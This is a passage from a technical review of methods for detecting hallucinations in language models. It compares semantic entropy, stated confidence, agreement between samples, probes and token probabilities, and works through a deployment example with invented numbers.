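| *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* | Llama 3 8B on SQuAD | About 12% |
| Huang and colleagues | Five chat models on PopQA and TriviaQA | 5% to 16% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same models before chat training | 0.4% to 1% |
| Simhi and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Gemma on TriviaQA and Natural Questions | 9% to 43% |

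Huang and colleagues then sampled ten more answers for each of the chat models' confident errors. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the same false name. If that share holds for each model, between 3% and 11% of all errors were both highly confident and repeated. Among answers with a probability of 0.95 or higher, the chat models were wrong 11% to 26% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the models before chat training.

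Some of the increase comes from the chat format. In a separate comparison, Mistral 7B made 1,630 confident errors with its chat format and 864 without it, while the untrained version made 63. A chat format may encourage full sentences, whose predictable words raise the geometric mean.

The mix of persistent and random errors also depends on the type of question. According to *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, persist however the prompt is worded. On Med-HALT, a medical set, far more of the errors are random. A company therefore has to measure the mix on its own questions.

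### Where sampling fails

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, tested detectors on questions where repeated sampling gives little help. They sampled five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and kept only questions whose answers largely agreed. On three question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, and P(False), the counterpart of P(True), had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.68.

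Even these figures overstate how well sampling detects hallucinations. If all the samples had agreed on every question, discrete semantic entropy would always have been zero and its AUROC would have been 0.5. Its actual AUROC was 0.58 to 0.76, so the filter must have left some disagreement among the samples.

Liew and colleagues did better, at 0.70 to 0.78, with a signal from inside the model. They add a little random noise to the model's numerical representation of the question and measure how much this changes the gradient for the answer. They expect the change to be smaller for well-learned facts than for memorized errors. The method measures sensitivity to noise, so its success doesn't show that the model judges its answers. It may also flag rare facts that the model has memorized correctly.

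Huang and colleagues report a more severe failure, in which the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in models without chat training to 0.51 in chat models. The 0.51 was probably measured on a selection of confident answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.75 to 0.88 for four chat models on ordinary TriviaQA questions.

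### What a second signal adds to sampling

Researchers have combined stated confidence with agreement between samples since at least 2023, when Xiong and colleagues tried it in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* Podolak and Verma cite that study for the point that a single rating can hide a contradiction that a second sample would reveal. A model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

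*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent gains. The researchers tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, and every sample included a stated confidence. Their combined score is the unweighted average of the share of samples that gave the most common answer and the mean confidence of those samples. The table shows average AUROCs.

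| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Using both signals with two samples detects hallucinations better than using either signal alone with eight. Needing fewer samples saves compute, because a reasoning model generates a long trace for each one.

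With two samples, the agreement score can only be 0.5 or 1, so almost any finer signal would help, and this may explain much of the gain. With eight samples, adding stated confidence still raised the AUROC of agreement by 0.090 in mathematics, 0.065 in science and technology, and 0.057 in the humanities. Part of this gain could reflect noise in the agreement score, which would weaken the case for a separate judgment of answer quality, but the company would catch the extra errors either way.

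Adding a probe to semantic entropy has produced less reliable gains. Phillips and colleagues trained a correctness probe for each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and combined it with semantic entropy from ten samples. They describe consistent improvements over entropy alone, but in their detailed results the combination had a higher AUROC in only 5 of 12 cases, all with Qwen or Gemma, and the average change was −0.005. The AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.910 for Qwen on TriviaQA but fell from 0.772 to 0.628 for Ministral on medical questions.

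Adding a useful second signal should not lower the score this much. The score probably fell because the researchers fitted the probe and the combination on the same 700 questions. The probe is more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the combination gives it too much weight. Fitting the combination on the probe's predictions for held-out questions would avoid this. Each test set also had only 150 questions, which makes single comparisons noisy.

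The Qwen result still shows that a probe can add information that semantic entropy misses. Many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe often gave the wrong ones a higher risk. But the probe used only the question, so the result is not evidence of a judgment of the finished answer.

A company with access to token probabilities may not need sampling for short answers. In *The First Token Knows*, adding agreement between samples to the confidence at the first token raised AUROC by an average of only 0.021. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models. Token margin, a low-compute score from token probabilities, reached 0.718 for Llama and 0.887 for Qwen, while semantic entropy reached 0.691 and 0.892. With 200 questions per model, these differences are well within sampling error.

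A model can also be trained to give a single confidence rating that reflects the information from several samples. Li and colleagues trained two models to state a confidence based on how often ten samples were right and how much the wrong ones varied. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.73 for Mistral 7B and from 0.59 to 0.64 for Llama 3 8B. However, the training teaches a model to state more confidence in a repeated error than in varied ones, because when all ten samples are wrong, the target is 0.25 if they are identical and 0 if they all differ.

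### Reasoning before rating

Podolak and Verma tested whether a model's stated confidence improves when it reasons first. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B 270 questions and controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off or by adding "Wait" to make it continue. They computed semantic entropy from ten short answers that the model gave without reasoning.

| Method | Average tokens | AUROC, factual questions | AUROC, mathematics |
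|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, short reasoning | 223 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The factual questions give the fairer comparison because accuracy on them hardly changed with reasoning, from 51% to 53%. Little of the improvement in the ratings therefore came from better answers. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 27% to 56%, so the model was rating a different set of answers.

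The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o mini, read DeepSeek's reasoning, list the candidate answers in it, and estimate which one DeepSeek would choose. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the entropy of these estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report. In their view, reasoning is a form of sampling in text, and the confidence rating summarizes the alternatives that came up.

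The reader's success is weaker support for this than it seems. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often disagreed about individual answers even though they were equally useful overall. The prompt instructed DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence while reasoning, so a trace can contain remarks such as "I'm pretty confident", which reveal the model's own assessment to any reader. GPT-4o mini also knows many of the facts itself.

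A model can test an alternative in its reasoning as well as mention it. When asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, DeepSeek considered Oxford, rejected it because Oxford has the Ashmolean, and settled on Cambridge. Ten short samples might include Oxford, but not a reason against it. Such a check evaluates a possible answer, even if it happens in the text and not in hidden activations. Researchers could test whether these checks add to the signal by giving the reader only a list of the candidates and how often each appeared. If the reader did just as well, counting alternatives would be enough to explain the signal.

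Del and colleagues found that ratings given after long reasoning still added information to agreement among eight samples, which fits poorly with pure counting. They also had the model read its finished trace and rate the answer in a second pass. With a simple prompt, this scored 0.704 in mathematics, compared with 0.732 for a rating given along with the answer. The second pass did slightly worse than that rating in science and slightly better in the humanities. A second full sample is therefore a better use of computation than rereading the first.

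### A deployment example

Suppose a company's model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. The company withholds answers with low sequence likelihood, then considers withholding the remaining answers that score low on a second signal. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Rule | Answers withheld | Errors caught | Good answers withheld | Error rate among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
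| Show everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0% |
| Likelihood threshold | 230 | 110 | 120 | 11.7% |
| Likelihood threshold, then second signal | 294 | 140 | 154 | 8.5% |
| Stricter likelihood threshold | 294 | 125 | 169 | 10.6% |

Adding the second signal catches 15 more errors and withholds 15 fewer good answers than a stricter likelihood threshold that withholds the same 294 answers (140 errors caught against 125). Comparing it with the original, looser threshold overstates the benefit. The second signal then catches 30 more errors and withholds 34 more good answers, but withholding more answers by any sensible rule would catch more errors.

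The amount of computation needed to catch those 15 extra errors depends on the signal. Only the 770 answers that pass the likelihood threshold need a second check. Asking the model to state its confidence takes 770 short requests, or about 51 for each extra error caught. Measuring agreement among ten new samples takes 7,700 more answers, or about 513 per extra error. Agreement also can't catch an error that recurs in every sample, so if 50 of the 90 errors that pass the threshold do, it can catch at most the other 40.

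The same detector is less useful when errors are rare. With a 20% error rate, the second signal withholds 1.1 good answers for each error it catches. With a 5% error rate, it would withhold 5.4, assuming it flagged the same proportions of right and wrong answers. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar decline with their probe of a separate observer model. Its F1 score, which drops when a detector misses errors or raises false alarms, was 0.74 to 0.76 overall but about 0.40 for replies from two models that made unsupported statements in only about 10% of cases.

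A company can choose its threshold on a set of graded answers, but the error rate may differ once the system is in use. Phillips and colleagues tuned thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30%. With Ministral on biomedical questions, the actual rate differed from the target by an average of 7.1 percentage points using semantic entropy alone and 6.1 with the probe added.

### Scoring the claims in a long answer

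Each claim in a long reply needs its own confidence score, because a single score for the whole text doesn't show which claims are false. If 29 of the 30 claims in a biography are true, withholding the whole text loses 29 true claims.

Checking individual claims by sampling takes a lot of computation. With one question per claim and ten sampled answers per question, the method of Farquhar and colleagues would need 300 short answers for the biography's 30 claims. Asking the model to state its confidence in each claim would take 30 short requests, or one request that lists all the claims. Fadeeva and colleagues' claim-conditioned probability needs no new samples, but it needs token probabilities and a small model to compare meanings.

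Probes can score claims using the original pass through the model. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Han and colleagues (2025) that uses linear probes on long texts with less computation than repeated sampling. Phillips and colleagues caution that their results cover only short answers and may not extend to long ones. Most evidence on combined detectors has the same limitation.

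When a reply is based on supplied documents, a detector can check each passage of the reply against them. LettuceDetect, a small classifier, marks the words that the documents don't support. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged LettuceDetect's highest score in each reply with their probe's score for the whole reply, which raised AUROC from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.924. The combined score is better for deciding whether to show a reply, and an editor can use the marked words to find what to check.

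### Choosing a signal by access and cost

The table matches signals to what a user can obtain. Training a probe also requires labeled answers, which can cost more than the computation.

| Available access | Suitable signal | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| One text reply | Stated confidence after reasoning | A few hundred tokens, or almost none if the model already reasons |
| Several text replies | Agreement and stated confidence together | At least one more full reply |
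| A text reply and its source documents | Probe of a separate open model | One pass through that model |
| Token probabilities | Sequence likelihood or first-token confidence | Almost none |
| Activations | Correctness probe combined with token probabilities | Almost none |

A closed model's stated confidence may be the only signal available for a single reply, and Podolak and Verma's results suggest asking for it after the model has reasoned. A user who can generate a second reply should also check whether the two agree.

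The separate observer models that Rathmayr and colleagues tested took 60 to 198 milliseconds per reply on one data-center processor. Such observers work for replies based on documents, but a small one may lack the information needed to check answers that a larger model produces from its training alone.

The user can also ask another model for a verdict, but that model's confidence has the same weakness. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), most of the specialized judge models made 10% to 30% of their errors with confidence of at least 0.9. The two GPT-6 models tested were even more overconfident.
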